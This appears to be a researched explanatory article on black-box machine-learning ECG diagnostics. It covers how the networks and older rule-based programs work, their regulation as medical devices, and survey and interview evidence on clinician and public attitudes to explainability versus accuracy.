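# Black-box machine-learning diagnostics in medical devices: clinician resistance, interpretability and adversarial vulnerability

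## How opaque ECG classifiers work and became medical devices

Machine-learning software now reads electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), X-rays, retinal photographs and other medical data, and returns a diagnosis or a warning. Developers mostly build this software by training it on many recordings labelled with the right answer. An optimisation procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The result is often a black box, or opaque model, which means that people cannot follow how it gets from input to answer, even with the code and all the numbers in front of them. Clinicians and outside critics have resisted these products, and two technical worries recur in their objections. One is that nobody can interpret the model, so nobody can explain its answers. The other is that researchers can construct adversarial examples,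 which are inputs altered so slightly that a human reader would not change the diagnosis, but the model gets it wrong. How much of the resistance either worry explains is an empirical question. The ECG is a useful case for studying it because computers had been reading ECGs for half a century before opaque models arrived.

### What an ECG records, and how older programs read it

An ECG is a graph of voltage against time. A technician sticks ten electrodes to the patient's limbs and chest, and the machine uses them to derive twelve signals, called leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles. A standard recording lasts about ten seconds. Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves. A small bump, the P wave, appears as the upper chambers (atria) activate. A sharp spike, the QRS complex, follows as the large pumping chambers (ventricles) activate, and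 then a broader T wave as the ventricles recover. In adults the QRS complex normally lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds. People who read ECGs measure such durations and the time between waves. A long gap between the start of the P wave and the start of the QRS complex means that the signal is passing slowly from the atria to the ventricles.

Hubert Pipberger's group reported the first attempt to have a computer interpret an ECG in 1960, according to the Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*. Later programs copied the human routine of measuring first and then judging, which *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) calls the classical, two-step approach. *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset* (Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works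 in the University of Glasgow's program and GE Healthcare's Marquette 12SL, two commercial programs that together run on millions of ECG machines. The software computes a median beat, a representative heartbeat with much of the noise removed, takes most of its measurements from that beat, and derives diagnostic statements from the measurements. The Glasgow program's output includes heart rate, the durations of the P wave and QRS complex, and the intervals between waves. *Normal limits of the electrocardiogram derived from a large database* explains that the program then sorts these quantities into the categories of the Minnesota Code, a written classification of ECG abnormalities. Such rules resemble textbook definitions. For example, the program reports sinus tachycardia if the heart's normal pacemaker is driving the rhythm and the rate exceeds 100 beats per minute, and anyone can check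 the rate by counting the beats.

These programs were never very accurate. *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway* describes a 1976 evaluation that put their overall accuracy at 80% and recommended that an experienced physician over-read the results. By 2006, computers were nonetheless interpreting more than 100 million ECGs a year. False alarms remain the chief complaint, although *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application for artificial intelligence–based interpretation* notes that clinicians can generally rely on the software when it reports a normal ECG. Cardiologists were therefore long used to working with fallible software, on the understanding that a person would look at the same tracing and correct the software's errors.

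### One recording through a neural network

Ribeiro and colleagues dropped the measuring step and did not define features such as the P wave for their model. They trained a convolutional neural network, in which each layer applies small numerical filters to the previous layer's output, to detect six abnormalities: slow conduction from the atria to the ventricles (first-degree atrioventricular block), right bundle branch block, left bundle branch block, abnormally slow sinus rhythm, abnormally fast sinus rhythm, and atrial fibrillation, in which the atria quiver instead of beating.

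The input is raw voltage. The software resamples each of the twelve leads to 400 readings per second, so a recording of seven to ten seconds yields 2,800 to 4,000 readings per lead. It then adds zeros to bring each lead to 4,096 values, for a total of 49,152.

The first layer has 64 filters. Each filter is a block of weights, 16 for each of the twelve leads, and covers 40 milliseconds of the recording at a time. At each position *t* the software multiplies every voltage *x* under the filter by the matching weight *w* and adds up the products:

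z(t) = Σ (over 12 leads) Σ (over 16 readings) w × x

It then rescales the result, replaces negative values with zero, and slides the filter along. A filter whose weights rise and then fall gives a large number wherever the voltage also rises and then falls, as at a sharp spike. The 64 filters turn the twelve signals into 64 new ones, and this layer alone contains 64 × 12 × 16 = 12,288 weights.

Four more blocks, each with two filtering layers, repeat the operation on the results. Each block also shortens the signal by a factor of four, from 4,096 positions to 16 in total, so each final number depends on several seconds of the original recording. A last layer computes one weighted sum *z* for each abnormality and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z). The six scores are independent because a patient can have several abnormalities at once. If a score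 exceeds a threshold, the software attaches the label. Ribeiro and colleagues used the test recordings to choose the thresholds that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, which probably inflates the published results a little.

The weights come from training. They start as random numbers. For each training recording the procedure compares the score *p* with the correct label *y* (1 if the abnormality is present, 0 if not) and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy:

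−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The penalty is small when the score is near the label and very large when it is near the opposite label. Training goes through the training recordings 50 times, adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty. The full dataset held 2,322,513 recordings from 1,676,384 patients of a public telehealth service in Minas Gerais, Brazil, and 98% of it was used for training. The labels came from cardiologists' reports cross-checked against the Glasgow program, so that program's older rules influenced what the new model learned.

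On 827 new recordings, the network matched or beat trainee doctors and medical students on the combined score for every abnormality. For most abnormalities the difference was too small to rule out chance, and only 13 of the test patients had atrial fibrillation. In a broader study, Strodthoff and colleagues trained classifiers on measurements from the Glasgow program, 12SL and an open-source tool, and compared their scores with published ones for a convolutional network that used raw voltages. The convolutional network did better across the full range of diagnoses, but the open-source tool's measurements did better on rhythm. Raw voltages evidently contain information that the traditional measurements miss, though not for every diagnosis.

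### Why the route is unreadable, and why that is not secrecy

The layer sizes that Ribeiro and colleagues give imply well over a million weights. Anyone could inspect each weight and do each multiplication by hand, but no weight represents heart rate or the length of an interval in the way that the number 100 represents a rate limit in the older programs. There is also no single correct set of weights. The team trained ten networks from different random starting points, and the resulting networks differed but were nearly equal in accuracy.

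For their error analysis, a cardiologist reviewed every mistake. When a trainee or student had erred, the cardiologist could meet with them and agree on the cause, sometimes a misunderstood definition and sometimes a lapse of attention. For the network's mistakes, the cardiologist had only the tracing and the wrong label. Of its 20 errors, 12 involved measurements that did not fit the textbook definition, mostly borderline ones (such as a heart rate just over 50, when a slow rhythm is defined as below 50), 4 occurred in noisy recordings, and 4 remained unexplained.

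Ribeiro and colleagues published both code and weights, so none of this was due to a lack of disclosure. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, distinguishes two conditions that people often group together as "black box". Some functions are too complicated for any human to comprehend, some are proprietary, and some are both. The Brazilian network is complicated but public. Marquette 12SL is nearly the opposite, since its source code is closed but GE prints the decision rules in the physician's manual. A commercial neural network is commonly both complicated and proprietary, and publishing it would not make it any easier to understand. Rudin points out that users of a public model at least know which variables it uses. Knowing this helps a good deal if the variables are age and blood pressure, but much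 less if they are 49,152 voltages.

### Findings a reader can and cannot check

A trained reader can confirm all six abnormalities in the Brazilian study on the tracing. Ribeiro and colleagues scored the network against readings of the tracings by two cardiologists, with a third settling disagreements. Agreement between the two ranged from 0.74 for first-degree block to 0.96 for left bundle branch block, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Still, a doctor who doubts the label "atrial fibrillation" can look for P waves and check whether the beats are regular.

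Other networks report conditions that a reader cannot reliably see on an ECG, such as a weak heart pump. The 2026 review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* says human readers are poorly equipped to pick out the subtle waveform patterns involved. It rates ordinary reading as only modestly sensitive to early heart-muscle disease, early weakness of the left ventricle, or atrial fibrillation that has yet to occur. Whether a reader can see the finding depends more on what the software is asked to detect than on the disease. For example, a reader can see atrial fibrillation that occurs during the recording, but not that a person whose rhythm is normal today will develop it next year.

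Cardiologists cannot rely on over-reading, the old safeguard, when the finding is not visible on the ECG. A cardiologist learns little from seeing that a flagged tracing looks unremarkable, because it might well look that way whether the flag was right or wrong. Checking the flag requires an ultrasound scan of the heart or waiting to see what happens. Opacity is therefore a bigger problem for these findings than for visible ones, which a clinician can verify on the tracing without knowing how the network arrived at its label.

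### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

When a clinician cannot verify an individual answer, the model's track record has to carry more of the weight, and three measures summarise it. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, a decision summary from the US Food and Drug Administration, supplies a worked example. The software flags ECGs that suggest hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. Added up over the three hospitals in the study, the counts are:

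| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 199 true positives (TP) | 25 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 92 false negatives (FN) | 2,880 true negatives (TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the software flags:

TP / (TP + FN) = 199 / 291 = 68.4%

Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves alone:

TN / (TN + FP) = 2,880 / 2,905 = 99.1%

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease:

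TP / (TP + FP) = 199 / 224 = 88.8%

The last figure is no guide to practice. About 9% of the study's patients had the disease, because the manufacturer had deliberately gathered cases. PPV depends on prevalence, the share of the tested population who are ill:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At the 0.2% prevalence that the FDA summary uses, PPV drops to 13.7%. Among 100,000 patients, 200 would have the disease. The software would flag about 137 of them, along with about 860 of the 99,800 patients without it. Even with 99% specificity, roughly six in seven flags would be false.

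### When software becomes a medical device

US law treats a product, including software, as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In December 2016 Congress excluded decision-support software that meets four criteria from this definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a slide presentation, explains the criteria. ECG software fails the first, which rules out anything that analyses a medical image or a signal from the body. The FDA's examples include detecting arrhythmias and even measuring repeated complexes on an ECG. An opaque model might also fail the fourth, which requires that a health professional be able to review independently the basis for a recommendation. But failing the first is enough to keep ECG software within the definition, so a rule-based program with its criteria printed in a manual is a device,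 just as a neural network is.

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k). In this submission, the manufacturer provides data to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one the FDA has already cleared (NIH, *De Novo Pre-Submission Meetings*, 2023). Viz HCM took the De Novo route, which is for novel devices of low or moderate risk that have no such predecessor. A device authorised this way can then serve as the predecessor for later 510(k)s (FDA, *De Novo Classification Request*).

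### What "resistance" can mean

Authorisation allows a company to sell a device but does not require anyone to buy or use it. "Resistance" can mean that a hospital refuses to buy the software, that clinicians refuse to use what their hospital has bought, that they see the output and ignore it, or that people object publicly, perhaps without ever having encountered the product. One form can easily occur without the others. For example, a cardiologist might sign a critical editorial and still follow the software's flags every working day.

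They also need different evidence. Sales and installation records show whether hospitals buy the tool, though a hospital may decline because of the price. Usage logs show whether clinicians open it. Finding out whether they ignore its output requires comparing their decisions with and without that output. This comparison measures reliance, the degree to which the output changes what they do. Surveys measure trust, an attitude that may predict reliance poorly. Published objections and interviews record the reasons people give, which may not be their actual reasons.

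Even good documentation of a refusal does not establish its cause. A doctor who ignores a Viz HCM flag may dislike opaque models, or may have noticed that most of the flags are false. Ignoring such a flag might be a mistake, but so would following every output, which would include cases of over-reliance, where the doctor's own judgement would have been better. Before blaming opacity, one would want to know how the same doctor responds to a model of equal accuracy and cost whose reasoning is visible. Before blaming adversarial examples, one would want the same comparison with an equally accurate model that small changes to the input cannot fool. For each kind of resistance, the question is how much of it would disappear if the model became readable, or robust to such changes, and nothing else about the device changed.

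## What clinicians and patients say about unexplained AI diagnosis

Researchers have often asked people why they resist opaque diagnostic software. The answers depend on whether respondents could name explanation as something they wanted and whether they had to give anything up to get it, which is why the results look contradictory at first.

### Surveys of physicians

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. The association gives no response rate. Physicians rated how important each of 21 attributes was "in facilitating the adoption of tools using AI into your practice", and a majority gave 19 of them a score of 4 or 5 out of 5. Validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body ranked highest at 88%, with data privacy at 86%. Other leading requirements were a channel for reporting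 problems, coverage under ordinary malpractice insurance and integration with the electronic health record. Only recommendation by leaders in the field (48%) and use by colleagues (44%) fell short of a majority.

The seven attributes named in the published results do not include an explanation of the software's output. Either the association did not ask about it or the answer was unremarkable. In a separate question, physicians ranked seven regulatory actions by importance. Clear liability frameworks came first, with 31% ranking them top, ahead of closer FDA oversight and monitoring products after they reach the market. None of the seven actions would have required an explanation of the software's output. Many respondents were probably not thinking of diagnostic software, since 39% used AI to summarise research and care standards but only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.

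In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, Bouali, Domart and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 756 professionals, 440 of them cardiologists or cardiology trainees (about 6% of the national total). The team recruited openly through medical societies, newsletters and social media, so there is no response rate, and the median age of 37 suggests that keen users of technology were over-represented. Respondents ranked barriers, ethical concerns and aids to adoption, and the team estimated the probability that each item would be ranked first. The top barrier was technological complexity combined with lack of training (29%). The top ethical concerns were algorithmic bias (30%) and data privacy (28%). Training (41%) and integration into existing workflows (29%) were the most popular aids, while financial or policy incentives scored under 2%. Some respondents may have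 counted opacity as "technological complexity", but the questionnaire combined that with lack of training, so the two can't be separated.

In the same survey, 64% of the cardiologists reported high confidence in AI for treatment decisions, and 84% reported high confidence in AI that gives a rationale. The software was hypothetical, and no respondent saw an actual rationale. The first question was also specifically about treatment, so the two questions may differ in more than whether the AI gives a rationale.

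In *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, von Wedel and Hagist (2022) asked German radiologists to choose between hypothetical products that differed in provider, application, effect on quality, time saved and price. Explanation was not among these features, so the study cannot show whether it would affect radiologists' choices.

### Clinicians asked about AI-ECG

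Studies of machine-learning software that reads ECGs, usually called AI-ECG, are smaller but more specific. Most of the people interviewed had never used the software.

*Barriers, facilitators and strategies for the implementation of artificial intelligence‐based electrocardiogram interpretation* (Arends, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) is a Delphi survey conducted in the Netherlands. Participants considered an algorithm for AI-based electrocardiogram interpretation (AI-ECG) in patients with chest pain. They first proposed barriers and aids to adoption, then voted on which were relevant, and finally ranked those that at least 70% had accepted. Forty people started and 25 finished, including eight ambulance professionals and five cardiologists. Only one of the 25 had used AI-ECG in practice. The response rate is unknown.

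Four barriers remained after the vote. Poor model performance was clearly the worst, followed by the lack of a check on ECG quality, poor integration with existing workflows and poor presentation of the output. Explainability came ninth among the twelve aids to adoption, with an average rank of 7.9. Faster recognition of subtle abnormalities came first, with 4.1. Financial benefit (8.4) and legal considerations (8.9) ranked below explainability, though with so few participants the order near the bottom could easily have been different. In the interviews and focus groups that followed, some participants thought explanations would create trust, and others said accuracy and reliability mattered more.

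British clinicians favoured accuracy more strongly. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 clinicians from emergency medicine, cardiology, anaesthesia, critical care and general practice, recruited through mailing lists and word of mouth. The researchers defined explainability strictly, as people's ability to understand every step by which an algorithm produces its output. Most interviewees had no particular wish for this as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. An emergency physician said of clinical practice, "I actually want to know less, because we are overwhelmed". This result is more persuasive because the researchers were developing an explainable ECG algorithm and had shown it to the interviewees.

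The same clinicians described the automated readings already printed on their ECGs with words such as "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous". Several had learned early in their careers to ignore them. This distrust comes from false alarms. Technical opacity cannot be its main source, because the older programs follow written rules, at least some of which a doctor can look up in a manual. But rules in a manual are little help at the bedside, and one trainee anaesthetist described these programs as black boxes too, because the machine shows a conclusion without its reasoning.

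Interviewees liked coloured highlighting that showed which part of the ECG tracing mattered. A junior doctor recalled being terrified when a machine printed "STEMI", a type of heart attack that shows on an ECG, above a tracing where the doctor could not find one. Highlighting the relevant waves would have let the doctor check the claim. Asking for highlighting is a much smaller demand than asking to understand the algorithm, but a questionnaire item about "explainability" may capture either.

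The distinction also appears in *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026), which is based on interviews in early 2024 with 12 Stockholm physicians, none of whom had used AI-ECG. One other physician declined to take part. Eight of the 12 were referred by the first four, so they may have shared an outlook. One informant said doctors needed to know which part of the ECG the algorithm had considered. The article also cites that informant for the opposite view, that full transparency may be unnecessary because doctors already act on laboratory tests such as troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. Another would accept a bare number for a blood test of inflammation but wanted firmer evidence before believing an AI that suggested atrial fibrillation. A trained reader can check for atrial fibrillation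 on the tracing, so this informant wanted support where a doctor needs it least, though an unsupported answer may also be most irritating there. Physicians also worried about who would answer for a mistake and whether extra findings would add to their workload.

The best evidence from people who had used AI-ECG is older. Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, held focus groups and interviews with 29 primary care physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the Mayo Clinic between December 2019 and February 2020. All had received at least one positive result during EAGLE, a randomised trial of software that flags patients who probably have a weak heart pump. People cannot reliably see this condition on an ECG, so if opacity is what puts clinicians off, these participants should have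 mentioned it.

It did, but only in connection with talking to patients. Some clinicians said that unexpected results, the unexplainable nature of deep learning and the lack of guidance on false positives made these conversations difficult. One disliked the prospect of telephoning a patient to suggest heart failure "because a computer said so". Their other complaints were about the way the flags reached them and what followed:

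- The results arrived by email, outside the health record, and repeated reminders left clinicians unsure which alerts they had dealt with.
- A flag that came between appointments could mean an extra half-hour phone call.
- The recommended ultrasound scan was expensive, and some doubted that it was worth the cost when so many patients might turn out to be healthy.
- The software sent every result to the primary care clinician, even if an emergency department had ordered the ECG, so nobody was sure who should act.

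The clinicians' suggestions for improvement included proof of better patient outcomes, clearer responsibility and help with communicating results, but not an explanation of how the algorithm reached its answer. In *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025) report worries about over-reliance and data security at two English hospitals that had tried AI for stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test of the heart under exertion. Participants also discussed transparency, but only about the fact that AI was being used.

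The Mayo, British and Stockholm interviews record no concerns about adversarial examples, though the Stockholm interviews do record a general worry about cybersecurity. Clinicians may never have heard of adversarial attacks, in which case fear of them can hardly be why they resist AI diagnosis.

### When explanation costs accuracy

Clinicians and patients say they prefer explainable AI when they don't have to give anything up for it. In a survey of 170 physicians by Diprose and colleagues, 88% of respondents preferred explainable AI to unexplainable AI. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that clinicians who had been shown explanations called them useful in 20 of 22 assessments. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed a convenience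 sample of 13,806 patients in 43 countries, who generally supported AI but preferred explainable systems and physician-led decisions. Asking people whether they want explanations is informative only when there is a trade-off, because otherwise they have little reason to say no.

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) report seven studies with 2,475 members of the public. They asked how important it was that an AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately". Average ratings in representative US and UK samples were about 3.7 out of 5, and people cared more about explainability when the stakes were higher. In another study, ratings stayed above 3.7 whether the AI was right 60% or 90% of the time.

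The team then asked people to set a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In a representative US sample of 1,344, the average position was 0.32 points from the midpoint, on the accuracy side. High stakes pushed people further towards accuracy, although they had also made people rate explanation as more important when it didn't require giving up accuracy.

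The preference for accuracy is real but modest. The published test statistic, 19.00 over 6,720 answers, implies an average shift of 19/√6,720, or about 0.23 standard deviations, so individual answers varied a great deal. The additional effect of high stakes was smaller, at 0.06. The five slider scenarios covered vaccine allocation, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights, and none involved diagnosis. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of avoiding mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

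Diagnosis did feature in two citizens' juries, in which van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied how people decide after hearing evidence. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry spent five days questioning expert witnesses and debating. The organisers chose them from 451 applicants to resemble the English population, and 23 of the 36 began by saying they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automated decisions. The jurors then voted on which of three systems an organisation should choose in four settings:

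| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Job recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: as accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: more accurate than human experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the two health scenarios, 86% and 92% of jurors chose the unexplained system, compared with 25% and 22% in recruitment and criminal justice. Jurors said that a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and they doubted that there was one best person for a job. For a stroke, they thought speed and accuracy could save a life, and one juror recalled evidence that patients seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Even so, 10 of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important that a stroke patient receive an explanation. The witnesses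 may also have contributed to the gap, since those in the health scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney, whereas those in the other scenarios were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters.

A Danish survey seems to support the opposite conclusion. For *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) received complete answers from 1,027 of the 1,678 people they contacted (61.2%). In this conjoint survey, respondents repeatedly chose between packages of features, and the researchers calculated how much each feature contributed to the choices. A physician's final responsibility for the decision accounted for 46.8%, explanation for 27.3%, testing for discrimination for 14.8% and performance for only 6.6%.

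Such weights depend on the range of options. Every AI in the Danish survey was at least as good as a physician, and Ploug and colleagues say that including worse ones would probably have made performance count for more. This cannot be the whole reason for the contrast with the juries, because most jurors also preferred system C to system B, neither of which was worse than a human expert. The Danish results include a score for each feature, so one can estimate how the Danes would have valued B and C, if everything else about the two systems were equal:

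B: equally good (−0.319) + less explainable than a physician's decision (−0.270) = −0.589

C: significantly better (0.267) + no explanation (−0.836) = −0.569

On these averages the two systems are practically tied, but the jurors preferred C to B by 31 votes to 5 for stroke and 33 to 2 for kidneys. The two sets of descriptions match only roughly, but the rest of the gap probably comes from how people reached their answers. Jurors spent days on named conditions and heard what an error would mean, whereas the Danes read a short introduction and chose between abstract packages. In another conjoint study, by Haggenmüller and colleagues, dermatology patients gave explainability 26.6% of the weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*. The preference for accuracy in health evidently depends on the study method, so "the public prefers accuracy" is too strong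 a summary.

All these respondents answered as citizens or patients. Clinicians might choose differently. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest this could be because patients are used to leaving a diagnosis to somebody else, while physicians would be handing over part of their own role and may still have to justify the result. The closest evidence for clinicians comes from the British interviews, but these presented accuracy as guaranteed, which no real product can offer.

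### Stated reasons and actual decisions

The Mayo study offers a rare chance to compare the reasons clinicians gave with what they did. Barry and colleagues chose the five care teams that had ordered the recommended scan most often and the five that had ordered it least often. Neither the interviewers nor the researchers who coded the transcripts knew which teams were which. The researchers found no prominent differences in themes between the two groups. Both had much the same complaints about the software, so the complaints alone do not explain why some teams ordered fewer scans. With only ten teams, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, and the teams' patients may have differed too.

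The interviewer's questions also influence which reasons come up. Allgårdh and colleagues acknowledge that their prepared questions may have brought forward topics already prominent in the literature, and opacity is one of those topics. A physician asked about algorithmic transparency will usually have something to say, even if they had never thought about it in clinic. Clinicians who want explanations may also lack the time to read them. Cardiologists who tried an explainable tool for monitoring atrial fibrillation, described in *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, warmly praised its explanatory features, but one of them admitted having little time in the clinic to study tracings and risk scores closely.

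Accounts of particular decisions are somewhat better evidence than general opinions, though memory can simplify them. One Mayo clinician described receiving flags for patients already known to have heart disease, for whom the warning made no sense. After the first couple, the clinician said, "I started almost disregarding" them. Explaining the network's reasoning would not have made the flags more useful, but excluding patients with a known diagnosis might have.

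## The arguments for and against diagnosing with a model nobody can explain

Opacity might be a good reason for clinicians to avoid using a model, even if it is not what puts most of them off. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about this, largely because they disagree about two factual questions: how much using an interpretable model reduces accuracy, and how far testing a model can replace understanding it.

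### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin holds that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Opaque models are harder than readable ones to check, to repair and to combine with facts the software did not have.
2. For most high-stakes problems, someone could build a readable model that is just as accurate.
3. Developers should therefore build the readable model, and users should insist on it.

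The second premise matters most, since a doctor might accept all the drawbacks in the first if the opaque model caught more disease. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily costs accuracy. There is good evidence for her view in structured data, which consists of tables of meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms run on the same dataset differed by at most 1% in performance. Because the team could read the models, it found errors in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions considerably. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for a black box plus an explanation, but readable models did just as well.

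Another of Rudin's examples is weaker. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict re-arrest, takes in more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and past offences predict about as well on data from one Florida county. Rudin thinks people could understand COMPAS if its owner published it, so the comparison is stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect readable models to exist. A finite dataset cannot single out one best model, so many models fit it almost equally well. If this collection, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained ten networks that performed almost equally well, which is consistent with the first half of the argument, but all ten were unreadable. Having many good models makes a simple one more likely but does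 not guarantee it, and Rudin acknowledges that finding one can be a very hard computational problem.

Raw ECG voltages are not structured data in Rudin's sense, but software can turn them into structured data by measuring the waves. Strodthoff and colleagues found that classifiers using raw voltages did better overall but not on rhythm, which suggests that the accuracy lost by using measurements instead depends on the diagnosis. Their comparison is an imperfect test of Rudin's claim, because a classifier that combines many measurements can be as hard to follow as a neural network.

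Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage on images, and proposes building the explanation into the network. Chen, Li and colleagues added a layer that stores small pieces of training images as prototypes. To classify a photograph of a bird, their network measures how closely parts of it resemble the stored pieces, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. The comparison the user sees is part of the computation, and these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. The network still learns for itself what counts as similar, so a cardiologist using such a model on ECGs could see which past heartbeat had matched, but perhaps not why the match mattered.

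Rudin's policy proposal is milder than the paper's title. For certain high-stakes decisions, it would bar an opaque model only where a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The stricter rule would allow a network that detects weak pumping of the heart until someone built a readable model that performed as well. The weaker rule would still be useful, because a company has little reason to look for a simple model that anyone could copy.

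In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues accept Rudin's point about structured data but expect simple models to lose accuracy on images and genetic sequences. One of their examples is an ECG product, RhythmAnalytics, which uses a neural network to predict more than 15 types of abnormal rhythm. They argue that understanding matters less in such cases if the opaque model is more accurate. That condition is doubtful here, since Strodthoff and colleagues found that measurements did better for rhythm. Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing, such as deciding who gets a dialysis machine, where they think fairness may justify giving up some accuracy for open criteria. By contrast, nearly all the jurors in the English citizens' juries chose the unexplained system in a similar case, matching kidneys to patients.

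### Errors that nobody can catch case by case

Opacity could be a reason for caution even where no interpretable alternative exists. A model may give right answers for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. A clinician who cannot see the reasons cannot tell when this is happening, and so has no sound basis for accepting or overruling a particular answer. Rudin gives the example of a neural network for chest X-rays, which Zech and colleagues noticed was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, a label for the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word can help a model predict disease without revealing anything about the lungs.

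The same problem arises when a doctor disagrees with a model. Suppose a network labels an ECG abnormal and the cardiologist knows that the patient takes a drug that alters the tracing. If the label came from written rules, the cardiologist could check whether the drug's effect had triggered it, but nobody knows how far to discount an opaque model's answer.

One reply is that a separate method can supply the missing reasons afterwards. This post-hoc method might fit a simpler model to the opaque one's outputs or highlight the parts of an image that most affected the answer. Both Rudin and Babic and colleagues reject this approach. A perfectly faithful explanation would reproduce the model and make the original unnecessary, so an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong. If it matches the model 90% of the time, the user does not know which tenth of the explanations to ignore.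 Highlighting can also fail to distinguish between answers. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the highlighted regions for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same. Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels can produce a quite different explanation. They say such explanations give users "ersatz understanding", a false belief that they understand the model better.

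Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Doctors' accounts of their own judgements often don't match how they reached them, yet colleagues rely on those accounts. An explanation is worth having if it helps a doctor predict how the output would change with the input, or tell right answers from wrong ones more often. The comparison with colleagues is imperfect, since a doctor can question a colleague and may change the colleague's mind. But experiments can measure usefulness, and the results are mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting made radiologists more accurate, while DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports newer research in which explanations sometimes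 did more harm than good. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* also warns that many explanation methods may themselves add uncertainty.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object that explaining an output does not justify it. Even a perfect account of how a model reached its answer would not show that the answer is true. Hatherley and colleagues note that this applies to explanations of every kind. An explanation can still expose a bad reason, for example by highlighting the word "portable", provided the doctor can recognise the reason as bad.

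Critics of post-hoc explanations disagree about what to do instead. Rudin would replace the opaque model with an interpretable one. Babic and colleagues, like Ghassemi and colleagues, would keep the opaque model and test it thoroughly.

### Tested reliability and the comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that doctors may use a classifier because tests show that it is accurate, just as they may use a drug because trials show that it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise. In London's view, choosing a less accurate model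 because it is readable would mean missed disease and unnecessary tests.

Babic and colleagues apply the comparison to prescribers. Many physicians know little about a drug's trials, and trust it because the FDA has approved it and other experts have scrutinised it.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop a similar idea into a theory of justified belief, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a model's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can establish this without anyone following the model's reasoning:

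- comparison of the software's results with known solutions and experimental data
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result is merely an artefact of the way someone built the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

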